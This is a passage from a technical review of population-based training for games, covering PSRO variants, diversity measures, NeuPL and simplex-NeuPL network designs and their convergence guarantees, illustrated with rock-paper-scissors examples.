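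Pipeline PSRO saves time, but it doesn't solve either problem that Liu and colleagues describe. Each network still has to learn the basic skills for itself, and researchers still have to choose the threshold at which a policy counts as finished.

### Filling in the payoff table

Every new policy also has to play the existing ones, so that the solver knows how they compare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that these games took much more of PSRO's running time than training did. If N players have M policies each, and every combination of policies needs K games for a reliable average, the newest policies require this many games:

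(M^N − (M − 1)^N) × K

With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination, the total is (10,000 − 6,561) × 1,000, or about 3.4 million games. Training one best response usually takes only about 10,000 games. The difference is smaller with two players but grows with the population, because the total rises from 19,000 games when each player has 10 policies to 199,000 when each has 100.

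Simulation-Free PSRO gets its information from the training games instead. After each game against a saved policy, it records the result and gives more probability to the saved policies that have recently done well against the learner. It keeps only a fixed number of policies so that each one gets enough games. When the collection is full, it sorts the policies into Nash clusters and discards the weakest member of the lowest cluster. Discarding the policy with the lowest average result would be riskier, because that policy might be the only one that beats a strong opponent.

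In experiments across several games, limiting the collection this way reduced exploitability compared with other methods that don't fill in the table. But the recorded results are imprecise, because the learner was improving while it played. Discarding policies can also restart a cycle. In the weighted game, a collection that can hold only two of the three moves always has a population exploitability of at least 1/4.

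A payoff table also leaves out everything that happens during a match. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) replaces it with a simplified tree of the game in which each branch stands for a learned policy. The solver can then combine one policy's opening with another's reply. The tree would grow exponentially if every new policy were added everywhere, so the method adds each one only at selected points. In tests that included a bargaining game, PSRO converged faster when the solver required sensible play at every point in the tree, including points that equilibrium play would never reach.

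### Three meanings of diversity

PSRO with an equilibrium solver stops growing once the population contains an equilibrium, and Balduzzi and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming. For example, a rock-paper-scissors population might consist of three cautious policies, each of which plays a different favourite move 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. An equal mixture of the three is the equilibrium, so PSRO stops. But against an opponent who always plays rock, the policy that favours paper wins 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a game on average, whereas "always paper" would win 1.

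PSRO can also get stuck before it reaches an equilibrium. If its responses are only approximate, it may keep producing policies similar to those it already has. For both reasons, researchers have tried rewarding new policies for being different, but *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that there was no consistent definition of diversity.

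A new policy can differ from those in the population in the actions it takes or in its results against them. It can also help the population against opponents from outside. A policy often has some of these properties but not others. Suppose the population is {rock, paper} in the weighted game, players may use either hand, and a player may forfeit for a loss of 2. The table shows the effect of adding one more policy.

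| New policy | New behaviour? | New results? | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with the left hand | yes | no | stays at 1/4 |
| Always forfeit | yes | yes | stays at 1/4 |
| Scissors | yes | yes | falls to 0 |

Only scissors helps against an outside opponent, but a method that rewards new behaviour could just as well produce left-handed paper, and one that rewards new results could produce a policy that always forfeits.

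### Building on strengths

Balduzzi and colleagues' own method, rectified Nash response, aims for differences in results that also matter in competition. It finds the equilibrium of the payoff table and selects every policy with positive probability in it. To "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses", each of these policies trains further against only the policies it beats or ties with, in proportion to their equilibrium probabilities.

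In rock-paper-scissors, a population stays more diverse if its policies build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses. Rock loses to paper, so training it against paper makes it more like scissors. Training paper against scissors likewise makes it more like rock. If all three policies train against the opponent that beats them, they move towards one another and the range of strategies shrinks. They move apart if each trains against the opponent it already beats.

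The training objective corresponds to a measure that Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity. Let p(i) be policy i's equilibrium probability, and let A(i, j) be its payoff against policy j:

d = the sum, over all pairs where i beats j, of p(i) × p(j) × A(i, j)

In the weighted game, rock's wins over scissors contribute 1/4 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/8. Paper's wins over rock and scissors' wins over paper also contribute 1/8 each, so d = 3/8. For {rock, paper}, where the equilibrium plays only paper, d = 0.

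Rectified Nash response outperformed ordinary PSRO in two resource-allocation games, but it can miss the best strategy. McAleer and colleagues proved this by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors. The new move has a payoff of 2/5 against each of the other three, so the equilibrium is to play it every time.

Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3. Rock now trains against rock, which it ties, and scissors, which it beats. Against an even mixture of the two, rock earns 1/2 and the fourth move earns only 2/5, so the best response is still rock. By the same reasoning, paper stays paper and scissors stays scissors. The method then stops without adding the fourth move, although that move beats every mixture of rock, paper and scissors.

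Ordinary PSRO solves this game. Its new policy would train against all three moves together, where rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 and the fourth move earns 2/5. Rectified Nash response misses the fourth move because no policy faces the opponents it loses to. Balduzzi and colleagues describe another possible failure, in which the method would collect large numbers of specialists because every policy has a trick that works on only one opponent. Experience with StarCraft also counts against the method, since DeepMind's AlphaStar team found that fixing weaknesses mattered more than building on strengths.

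### Measuring the spread of results

In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) measure a population's diversity by comparing the results of all its policies, including those that the equilibrium doesn't use. Despite the word "behavioural" in the title, the measure doesn't compare the policies' actions. It uses a determinantal point process, which draws random subsets and makes subsets of similar items unlikely. The population's diversity is the average number of policies in such a subset.

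Two policies are enough to show how this works. Against rock, paper and scissors, rock's payoffs in the weighted game are (0, −1, 2) and paper's are (1, 0, −1). The calculation starts by multiplying these lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the products:

- rock with rock: 0 + 1 + 4 = 5
- paper with paper: 1 + 0 + 1 = 2
- rock with paper: 0 + 0 − 2 = −2

These products give each subset a weight. The empty subset has weight 1, rock alone has 5 and paper alone has 2. The weight of the pair is the determinant 5 × 2 − (−2) × (−2) = 6. A subset's probability is its weight divided by the total weight, 14. The average subset size is therefore (5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 2)/14 = 19/14, or about 1.36.

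If a second copy of rock replaces paper, the determinant becomes 5 × 5 − 5 × 5 = 0, so the pair never occurs and the average size is 10/11, or about 0.91. A near copy also adds very little. Perez Nieves and colleagues contrast this with counting the payoff table's independent rows. By that count, if a population already has a policy that plays rock 99% of the time, one that plays it 98% of the time could count as much as a new strategy.

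For larger populations, the same average comes from a single formula. M is the table of payoffs, Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix:

diversity = trace of (I − (M Mᵀ + I)⁻¹)

Each new policy is trained to maximise its payoff against the current mixture plus a constant times the diversity of the population once that policy is added. In McAleer and colleagues' four-move game, the diversity term favours the move that rectified Nash response misses. The population's diversity is 2.15 if the fourth move is added, compared with 1.67 if another copy of rock, paper or scissors is added.

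But the measure can also reward a useless policy. If the population is {rock, paper} in the weighted game and the opponents are still rock, paper and scissors, adding scissors raises the diversity to 1.71. Instead adding a policy that always forfeits, with payoffs of (−2, −2, −2), raises it to 2.25. The payoff in the objective discourages forfeiting only if the constant is small enough.

### A wider spread can be a worse choice

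Methods like this one try to expand the gamescape, which Balduzzi and colleagues define as the set of all payoff lists that mixtures of the population can produce. Yao and colleagues proved that a larger gamescape doesn't necessarily bring a population closer to an equilibrium. They warn that, without careful tuning, trying to enlarge it can even encourage a program to lose on purpose to get new results.

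Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every win is worth 1 and one player also has three stronger moves. Strong rock beats scissors and rock, strong paper beats rock and paper, and strong scissors beats paper and scissors. The player with the stronger moves has the population {scissors, strong rock, strong paper}, and the opponent's population contains only rock, paper and an even mixture of the two.

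The stronger player can add one of two policies. Strong scissors loses to rock and beats paper, as scissors does, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. An even mixture of rock and strong rock earns 1/2 against rock and −1 against paper. No mixture of the existing policies has these payoffs, so adding this one enlarges the gamescape.

Strong scissors is the better choice against the full game. Before adding anything, the player can guarantee an average of 1/5 by playing scissors 2/5 of the time, strong rock 2/5 and strong paper 1/5. Adding strong scissors raises the guarantee to 1/3, which the player gets by mixing the three strong moves evenly. Adding the mixture of rock and strong rock leaves the guarantee at 1/5, because strong rock alone does at least as well against every move.

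The gamescape doesn't capture the difference between strong and ordinary scissors because their results differ only against an opponent who plays scissors, and the opponent's population has no such policy. A score based on results against the current population can't measure how well a policy would do against opponents that nobody has trained yet.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Yao and colleagues' alternative, Policy Space Diversity, rewards behaviour instead. It considers all the mixtures that a player could make from the existing population, which they call the policy hull, and measures how far the new policy is from the nearest one. The objective is:

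payoff against the current mixture + λ × distance from the nearest mixture in the population

The number λ sets how much being different counts. The method measures distance by comparing how likely the two policies are to choose each action in the same situation, then averaging the difference over the situations that come up in play. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method samples some mixtures and uses the closest.

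Enlarging the policy hull never makes a population weaker, whereas enlarging the gamescape can. Yao and colleagues also prove that, with exact optimisation, the hull keeps growing until it contains an equilibrium. In Leduc poker, their method reached lower exploitability than three other versions of PSRO. The distance depends only on actions, so computing it doesn't require a payoff table.

Enlarging the hull may not lower population exploitability either. For example, adding a policy that always forfeits, or one that plays paper with the left hand, enlarges the hull of {rock, paper} but leaves the population just as exploitable. A large game allows many ways to behave differently, and most of them are probably useless, so the payoff term has to steer the new policy towards the useful ones. The best λ varied from game to game, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

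The theory also assumes that the opponents used to calculate distance have some chance of reaching every situation in the game, but the experiments used the current opponent mixture, which may never reach some of them. The method may therefore treat two policies as the same if they differ only in a situation that an unfamiliar opponent would create.

### Testing against outsiders

Global PSRO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, aims directly at usefulness against outside opponents. Ordinary PSRO commits to one mixture and adds whatever policy responds to it. Global PSRO compares several possible additions in each round:

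1. Choose several different mixtures of the current population and train a response to each.
2. For each response, suppose that it has joined the population, and estimate the resulting population exploitability. To do this, train an opponent from outside the population while adjusting the mixture to resist it.
3. Add the response that gives the lowest estimate, together with the opponent from its test.

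In the earlier example, this test would credit strong scissors for raising the player's guarantee, even though its results against the existing opponents were not new. It would give no credit to left-handed paper or forfeiting. Across several games, Global PSRO came closer to an equilibrium than earlier versions of PSRO with the same number of training games.

However, if the outside opponent fails to find a weakness, the estimate will be too low and the method may add the wrong policy. Zhang and colleagues adjust the score to make the choice less sensitive to such errors, but this doesn't remove the errors. The method also trains several responses and several test opponents in every round, which would take a great deal of computation if each began as a separate network. Global PSRO therefore trains them as conditional networks with shared parameters, so each policy can use what the others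 learn.

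## How one network holds the whole population

The conditional networks in Global PSRO follow a design that NeuPL applied to whole populations in 2022. One neural network plays every policy, and an extra input selects which one, so the network has to learn a basic skill, such as moving around a map, only once. All the policies train together until the run ends, so researchers don't have to decide when each one has finished.

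### A policy's label is its training task

Liu and colleagues write the network like this:

Π_θ(action | observations, σ)

Here θ is the network's weights, which all the policies share, and the output is a probability for each action. The extra input σ is a list with one probability for each policy in the population. Given the list σ_i, the network plays policy i. The same list sets the mixture of opponents that policy i trains against.

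Suppose that policy 1 always plays rock and policy 2 always plays paper. The input (0, 1, 0) makes the network play its response to policy 2, which should be scissors, rather than policy 2 itself. To play a mixture of the population, a player draws one policy at the start of each game and feeds in that policy's label. Feeding in the mixture's probabilities would instead produce a response to the mixture.

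### The interaction graph

The interaction graph is a table of all the policies' labels, one per row. Row i gives the mixture that policy i trains against. With a different table, the same training code implements a different method, as three graphs for a population of four show.

For self-play, every row is the same:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 trains against | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
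| Policy 2 trains against | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 3 trains against | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 trains against | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four identical labels all select one policy, and its only opponent is itself.

For fictitious play, each policy trains against all the earlier ones equally often:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 trains against | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 trains against | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
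| Policy 3 trains against | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 trains against | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The row of zeros means that policy 1 has no opponents and never trains. It is a fixed starting point, such as "always rock".

For PSRO with a Nash solver, each row is the equilibrium among the earlier policies. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, the finished graph looks like this:

| | 1 (rock) | 2 (paper) | 3 (scissors) | 4 |
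|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 trains against | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 trains against | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 3 trains against | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 4 trains against | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

NeuPL also accepts graphs with loops, which PSRO can't represent because it adds policies one at a time. For example, policy 1 could train against policy 3, policy 2 against policy 1, and policy 3 against policy 2. If the three start as rock, paper and scissors, each is the best response to its opponent and nothing changes. But if they all start as rock and update together, they all move to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, as in self-play. The PSRO graph avoids this because each policy depends only on earlier ones and the first never changes.

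A graph can include policies that researchers have already trained. Like the starting policy, these serve as opponents but stay fixed. Each needs its own label, which can't be a valid list of probabilities because those lists describe training tasks.

### When the population grows

Two policies with identical rows are the same policy, because the network gives the same output for the same input. The effective population size is therefore the number of distinct rows, and researchers using NeuPL set only its maximum.

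With a Nash solver, the graph gains a distinct row only when a policy beats the mixture it trained against. Policy i trains against the equilibrium among policies 1 to i − 1. If it wins on average, that mixture is no longer an equilibrium once policy i is in the payoff table, so the solver has to put a different mixture in row i + 1, and a new policy starts training. If policy i can't win on average, the old mixture is still an equilibrium, and the solver can return it again, which makes row i + 1 a copy of row i.

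In a transitive game, a policy that improves on all the earlier ones is the equilibrium by itself. Each row then puts all its probability on the policy just before it, and training closely resembles self-play. Researchers using NeuPL therefore don't have to decide in advance whether a game is cyclic.

The effective population size can overstate how varied a population is, because different rows may lead to the same behaviour. In the weighted game, paper is the best response both to rock and to an even mixture of rock and paper. Policies 2 and 3 in the fictitious play graph would therefore both play paper, though their rows differ.

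A population may also stop growing while a strategy that beats it still exists, because the graph stays the same whenever the network fails to find a winning response. If policy 1 already played the equilibrium mixture, nothing could beat it and the population would never grow. Liu and colleagues therefore started their rock-paper-scissors runs from a policy that strongly favoured rock.

### Rock-paper-scissors through the graph

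During training, NeuPL regularly recalculates the graph from its latest payoff estimates. Suppose that in the weighted game policy 1 always plays rock, while the other three are untrained and choose each move equally often. Rock's average payoff against them is 1/3 per game, so policy 1 is the equilibrium by itself and gets all the weight in every row. The table shows how the graph changes from there if ties between policies go to the older one.

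| Stage | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Policies in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Policy 2 plays paper | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Policy 3 plays 80% paper, 20% scissors | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| Policy 3 plays half paper, half scissors | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0) | 3 |
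| Policy 3 plays scissors | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0) | 3 |

The third stage contains the half-trained policy that led to an extra training run in PSRO. In NeuPL, policy 3 keeps training. Policy 4 duplicates some of policy 3's work for a while, because the best response to the half-trained version is also scissors. But once policy 3 plays scissors more than a third of the time, it loses to rock, and rock and paper return to row 4.

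By the last stage, policy 4 faces the equilibrium, against which every move earns 0, so its payoff doesn't favour any move. Liu and colleagues include a small bonus for randomness in training, which would push policy 4 towards playing every move equally often, and that strategy loses to rock on average. The safest way to use this population is therefore to draw policies 1, 2 and 3 with the probabilities in row 4. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, Liu and colleagues also saw the first three policies settle on rock, paper and scissors.

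### One epoch of training

An epoch is the period between two recalculations of the graph:

```
repeat for each epoch:
    payoffs = the estimator's value for every pair of labels
    graph = solver(payoffs)
    repeat for each iteration:
        training games (70%):
            learner = random choice among the distinct rows
            opponent = random policy, using the learner's row
            play, with the same network on both sides
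        evaluation games (30%):
            play random pairs from the whole population
        update the policy from the learner's side of training games
        update the value function from both sides of all games
        update the payoff estimator from all games
```

The learner is chosen at random from the policies other than the fixed starting policy. Both players use the same weights, but each receives its own label and sees only its own observations.

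The policy learns only from the learner's side of each game because the opponent isn't facing the mixture in its own row. When scissors trains against paper, for example, paper loses every game. Paper's task is to be the best response to rock, and it would stop being that if it learned from those losses.

For policy i, training maximises this quantity:

J(i) = the sum, over all j, of σ_i(j) × (expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when policy i plays policy j)

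Policy i receives the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on during the match. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula is a best-response objective with the row's probabilities as weights, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise it.

Training also uses a value function, Q(o, a, σ_i, σ_j). It predicts how much reward policy i will get against policy j if it takes action a after observations o and then plays normally. The value function receives the opponent's label, which the policy never does. This doesn't give the policy an unfair advantage, because the value function is used only during training.

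### Estimating the payoffs

PSRO's way of filling in the payoff table, with a separate batch of games for each new policy, suits NeuPL badly. Every policy changes constantly, so the results would soon be out of date. NeuPL instead trains a small network, φ, which takes two labels and predicts the payoff between them. Its loss for policies i and j is:

L(i, j) = the average, over situations o that arise when i plays j, of (φ(σ_i, σ_j) − V(o))²

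V(o) = the sum, over all actions a, of Π_θ(a | o, σ_i) × Q(o, a, σ_i, σ_j)

V(o) is policy i's expected value from situation o. Suppose policy 3 plays paper half the time and scissors half the time against rock in the weighted game. Paper earns 1 and scissors loses 2, so V is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2, and the loss is lowest when φ also predicts −1/2. In a game with many steps, the average covers every step of a match, so longer matches count for more.

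The evaluation games are necessary because the training games don't cover every pair. While policy 3 learns scissors, it trains only against paper, never against rock. Without the evaluation games, the estimator would have little evidence that rock beats scissors, and the solver might never put rock back in the mixture. Policies don't learn from the evaluation games, because otherwise policy 3 would respond to its losses against rock by moving away from scissors.

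Errors in φ affect which policies the population contains. If the estimator wrongly predicted that scissors loses to paper, the solver would treat paper as unbeaten, and row 4 would be the same as row 3. The population would stay one policy smaller until the estimate improved.

The 30% share is a compromise, because fewer evaluation games may give the solver poor estimates and more would slow the policies' learning. The length of an epoch is also a compromise. Recalculating the graph too often keeps changing what each policy is supposed to learn, while waiting too long leaves policies training against opponents they have already learned to beat. In running-with-scissors, a video game version of rock-paper-scissors, Liu and colleagues recalculated the graph after every 1,000 updates to the network.

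### Where the label enters the network

In running-with-scissors, each player walks around collecting rock, paper and scissors, and sees only a 4×4 patch of the map directly ahead. The game ends when one player tags the other or after 500 steps. The players then compare what they are carrying, and the rules of rock-paper-scissors decide the result. The network for this game has three parts:

- **Encoder.** It turns the current view and the player's inventory into a list of numbers.
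- **Memory.** A recurrent network combines each new list with a summary of everything the player has seen so far.
- **Policy head.** Four layers turn that summary into a probability for each action.

All the policies share the encoder and memory, and the label σ enters only at the policy head. Liu and colleagues base this design on the spinning-top picture of games, in which strategies differ in both skill and style. Every policy needs to recognise objects, move around and remember what it has seen, so the encoder and memory learn these skills from all the policies' games. Policies differ in which opponents they counter, so the head handles that choice.

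When policies share weights, training one can make another worse, which researchers call negative transfer. For example, one policy may need to pick up a pile of rocks that another needs to walk past. If the network couldn't tell the policies apart, training them would push the same weights in opposite directions. Because the label enters at the head, the encoder only has to learn to recognise rocks, and the head can learn both reactions. However, the memory doesn't receive the label, so it has to keep whatever any of the policies might need.

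This design reduces negative transfer but doesn't prevent it, because an update for one policy still changes the encoder, memory and head that all the others use. NeuPL's continued training can correct the damage, but only in situations that a policy meets in its own training games. A later paper, *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024), keeps older policies stable by training the network to match a frozen copy of itself.

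### Training on the mixtures in between

A NeuPL network can accept any list of probabilities as its label, but it trains only on the lists in its graph, and there may be no more than eight of them. Its behaviour on other labels depends on how it generalises. In the weighted game, it learns to play paper for (1, 0, 0) and scissors for (0, 1, 0). For (1/2, 1/2, 0), it might play half paper and half scissors, which earns 0 against the mixture in the label. Always playing paper is the best response and earns 1/2.

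Some researchers create new policies from labels between those of trained policies. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, trained a NeuPL variant on poker with 25 policies per player. They then generated 1,000 more, each from a random point between the labels of two randomly chosen policies. In Kuhn poker, these policies' results against a random opponent varied as much as those of 611 PSRO policies. But this method does not make any of the new policies a best response.

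Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, extended NeuPL to train on these labels too. With three policies, the possible mixtures form a triangle, with one policy at each corner. The general name for this shape is a simplex. Their method, simplex-NeuPL, makes a random choice before each update:

- With probability ε, it draws a random mixture σ and trains the network, with σ as its label, to beat that mixture.
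- Otherwise, it trains one of the distinct rows of the graph, as NeuPL does.

The random mixtures come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of probabilities that add up to 1. When its concentration setting is 1, every mixture is equally likely. Lower values favour mixtures dominated by one policy, and higher values favour more even ones.

Training on a limited number of mixtures can teach the network about the rest because neighbouring mixtures often have the same best response. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has only one best response, all sufficiently similar mixtures share it. In the weighted game, the triangle divides into three regions that meet at the equilibrium. Rock is the best response to 50% of the mixtures, paper to 31% and scissors to 19%.

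The rows of the graph still matter because they often put all their probability on one policy, which random mixtures rarely come close to doing. With eight policies and a concentration of 1, only one random mixture in 16 gives any policy more than half the probability. Liu and colleagues got worse results when they trained only on random mixtures, and also when they trained without them.

### Informed and uninformed policies

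After this training, the label can represent a player's belief about the opponent. An informed policy receives the opponent's true mixture as its label. An uninformed policy always receives the even mixture, which gives every policy in the population equal probability.

Neither policy is as safe as an equilibrium. The best response to an even mixture in the weighted game is always to play rock, so an uninformed policy would lose 1 point per game to anyone who always played paper. An informed policy has the same problem if its information is wrong. These policies have an advantage in longer games, where a player can watch the opponent before committing to a strategy.

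The opponent keeps the same policy for the whole match, so everything it does is evidence about which policy that is. Bayes' rule shows how a player should use that evidence:

P(policy j | observations) = P(observations | policy j) × P(policy j) / (the sum, over all k, of P(observations | policy k) × P(policy k))

For example, suppose the opponent in running-with-scissors collects rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, and the player finds a pile of rocks missing. If this happens 80% of the time when the opponent collects rock and 10% of the time otherwise, the probability that the opponent is collecting rock rises from 1/3 to 80%. Collecting paper now earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average, up from 0 before the player saw the missing pile. An informed player whose label shows that only 10% of opponents collect rock should be more cautious, because the same evidence raises the probability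 to only 47%.

Simplex-NeuPL trains the network only to win against opponents drawn from the mixture in its label. Remembering evidence about the opponent helps the network win, so training encourages it to keep that evidence in memory. No component calculates the probability of each opponent, and the network gets no reward for guessing the opponent correctly.

To check whether the memory holds information about which policy the opponent is using, Liu and colleagues added a small network that predicts the policy from the label and the memory. They blocked its training signal from reaching the main network, so it couldn't cause the memory to store anything extra. They tested it on Goofspiel, a game in which players bid hidden cards for prizes and see only who won each one. An opponent can play five cards in at most 120 orders, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each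 policy by adding up the chance of every order that fitted the results so far. The small network's predictions were close to these probabilities.

The test shows that the memory contains information about the opponent, but not that the policy uses it. Better evidence of use would be a win rate that rises as the policy sees more of its opponent. The inference also covers only opponents in the population, so the network can at best treat an unfamiliar opponent as a blend of the ones it has trained against.

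Other researchers train the opponent model directly. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker agent whose shared encoder feeds two heads, one that chooses the agent's action and one that learns to predict the opponent's. Keeping the heads separate reduces interference between the two tasks. The agent learns to act by imitating a blend of equilibrium play and the best response, and a setting controls the proportions.

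*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) keeps the opponent model outside the network. Its agent plays MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. During training, the agent counts how often each pattern of scouted evidence appears with each type of opponent. During a match, it turns those counts into probabilities and chooses the strategy with the best average result against the likely opponents. People can read these probabilities directly, unlike a network's memory. But this agent also treats an unfamiliar opponent as a mixture of known ones.

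### Other ways to divide the network

Since NeuPL, researchers have tried sharing different parts of the network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a population for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to serve as practice partners for a main agent. The partners share an encoder and a memory, but each has its own two-layer decision module instead of a label. Each new partner therefore adds only one small module, and the shared part needs to run only once to get every partner's choice.

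Separate modules let partners behave differently, but an ordinary cooperative objective doesn't make them do so. The researchers therefore add a training penalty that, when one partner takes an action, lowers the value the other modules assign to that action in the same situation. Like the other diversity rewards, this encourages difference whether or not it is useful. If only one action is sensible, the penalty discourages most partners from taking it. The design also has no labels, so it can't represent the mixtures between policies that simplex-NeuPL trains on.

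Freezing the shared part eliminates negative transfer. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) uses a population of language models that train one another. Four "teachers" write programming problems, and four "students" try to solve them. A teacher's reward rises as its student fails more often, but is zero if the student never succeeds. All eight share one language model whose weights never change, and each has its own small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The shared model takes up tens of gigabytes and each adapter only tens of megabytes.

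Updating one adapter neither harms nor helps the other members of the population. In NeuPL, all policies benefit when the shared encoder improves, whereas these models share only what the frozen model learned beforehand. To spread new skills, the method replaces the weakest quarter of the teachers and of the students every ten training steps. The replacements are altered copies of the strongest adapters or combinations of two of them.

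The MicroRTS agent lets its label affect more of the network. The label combines four commands, covering the economy, the types of unit to build, the army's position and the use of workers. The lists contain 4, 6, 4 and 2 options, which makes 192 combinations. Leenders and colleagues use the label to adjust the features that the encoder produces:

new feature = (1 + γ) × old feature + β

The network calculates a separate γ and β from the label for each type of feature. (This γ is not the discount factor.) If γ is −1, the label removes the original feature. In NeuPL, the label affects only the final decision, but here it can change what information the later layers receive. This gives each strategy more freedom, but the strategies have less in common.

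A conditional network may also ignore its label. To prevent this, Leenders and colleagues set a target of 80% success for each command and increased the reward for following any command that fell below it. They tested five commands by giving each one in some games and comparing the results with matched games without it. A command to build heavy units raised their share of new units from 0% to 100%. Commands to attack and to harass the enemy with workers made no measurable difference, though the network had met the criteria for both 79% of the time in training. The army advanced just as far without the attack command.

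The same problem could affect NeuPL. A graph with eight distinct rows gives the network eight training tasks, but the network may still play some of them in the same way. The payoff table can reveal this because policies that behave identically get the same results against every opponent.

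## What has been proved

NeuPL trains all its policies at the same time, so each one practises against opponents that are still changing, and it isn't obvious that training converges. In the 2022 paper that introduced the method, Liu and colleagues proved that it does under certain assumptions. They also proved that some mixture of the policies in a large enough population is then a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, so no outside strategy can beat it. How useful this guarantee is depends on whether the assumptions hold and how large the population must be.

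### Policies that settle in order

The proof applies to an idealised learner. Once its opponents stop changing, this learner finds an exact best response to them in finite time, and always the same one.

The graphs for PSRO and fictitious play give each policy only earlier policies as opponents, so their matrices are lower-triangular, with zeros above the diagonal. Policy 1 has no opponents and never changes. Policy 2 can face only policy 1, so it reaches its best response after a finite time and stays there. Policy 3 then faces only fixed opponents, so it settles too. The same reasoning applies to each later policy.

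With a Nash solver, the graph changes with the payoffs, but the argument still works. The solver computes row 3 only from the results between policies 1 and 2. Once those two policies settle, so do their results, then row 3, and finally policy 3. The solver must also return the same mixture whenever it gets the same table, because some tables have several equilibria. For example, if two policies both play paper, any split of paper's probability between them is equally good. A solver that kept changing the split would keep changing the label of the next policy. Liu and colleagues avoid this by always choosing the most even equilibrium.

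The last step is the double oracle argument. A policy that beats the equilibrium among the earlier policies must be new, and a finite game has a limited number of policies, so new ones eventually run out.

When several strategies are equally good, a learner with a bonus for randomness returns a random mix of them, and in general there are infinitely many possible mixes. In a 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues showed that the number of possible responses is finite if the learner always mixes the same set of strategies in the same way. Each set then produces one response, so a game with n deterministic strategies has at most 2ⁿ − 1 possible responses, or seven for rock-paper-scissors. Tic-tac-toe has roughly 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so training must eventually end, but the limit is too large to be a useful estimate of when.

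Unlike the idealised learner, a real one may miss a winning response, and the population then stops growing too early. Policy 2 may also approach its best response without ever reaching it, in which case policy 3's target would keep changing slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the proof might still hold in this second case, but they leave the question to later work. They also argue that the bonus for randomness makes the best response approximately unique, because the learner prefers the most random of several equally good policies. Their 2024 paper shows that this argument can fail in a very small game.

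### Situations that training never reaches

In this game, player 1 announces left, middle or right. Liu and colleagues explain that player 2 hears the announcement and then picks a direction, earning 1 if it differs from player 1's and losing 1 if it matches.

Suppose player 1 always announces left. Player 2's best response after hearing "left" is to avoid left, and the bonus for randomness makes middle and right equally likely. Player 1 never makes the other two announcements during training, so player 2 could respond to them in any way and still be playing a best response.

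This does no harm in PSRO, because each finished policy has its own network. Its behaviour after "middle" may be arbitrary, but it never changes. In a shared network, an update meant for another policy can change that behaviour. The table shows how player 2's policy might drift during training.

| | After "left" | After "middle" | After "right" | Player 1's best announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
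| Early | middle or right | middle | left | middle |
| Later | middle or right | left | right | right |
| Later still | middle or right | left | left | any, and all of them lose |

In all three rows, player 2's policy is a perfect best response to "always left". Its own training therefore never corrects the drift. But a player 1 policy that is learning to beat it has to learn "middle", then "right", and then finds that nothing works. Policies that train against that player 1 policy also have a moving target, and the population may never settle. (NeuPL's theorems cover symmetric games, and here the two sides differ. Tossing a coin for sides before each match makes the game symmetric without removing the problem.)

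The theorem is still correct, because it assumes a unique best response and this game violates that assumption. Liu and colleagues identify a condition, which they call full support, that rules the problem out. In every round of training, each situation in the game must have a positive probability of arising against the opponents a policy faces. Rock-paper-scissors meets the condition because players act in only one situation. Running-with-scissors, the video game version, probably meets it too, because its policies act randomly and see only part of the map. In Goofspiel, the card-bidding game, best responses are often deterministic, so many situations may never arise.

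Even full support is a weak safeguard in practice. A situation that arises once in a billion games satisfies the condition, but a learner that plays a million games will probably never see it.

### Freezing the old policies

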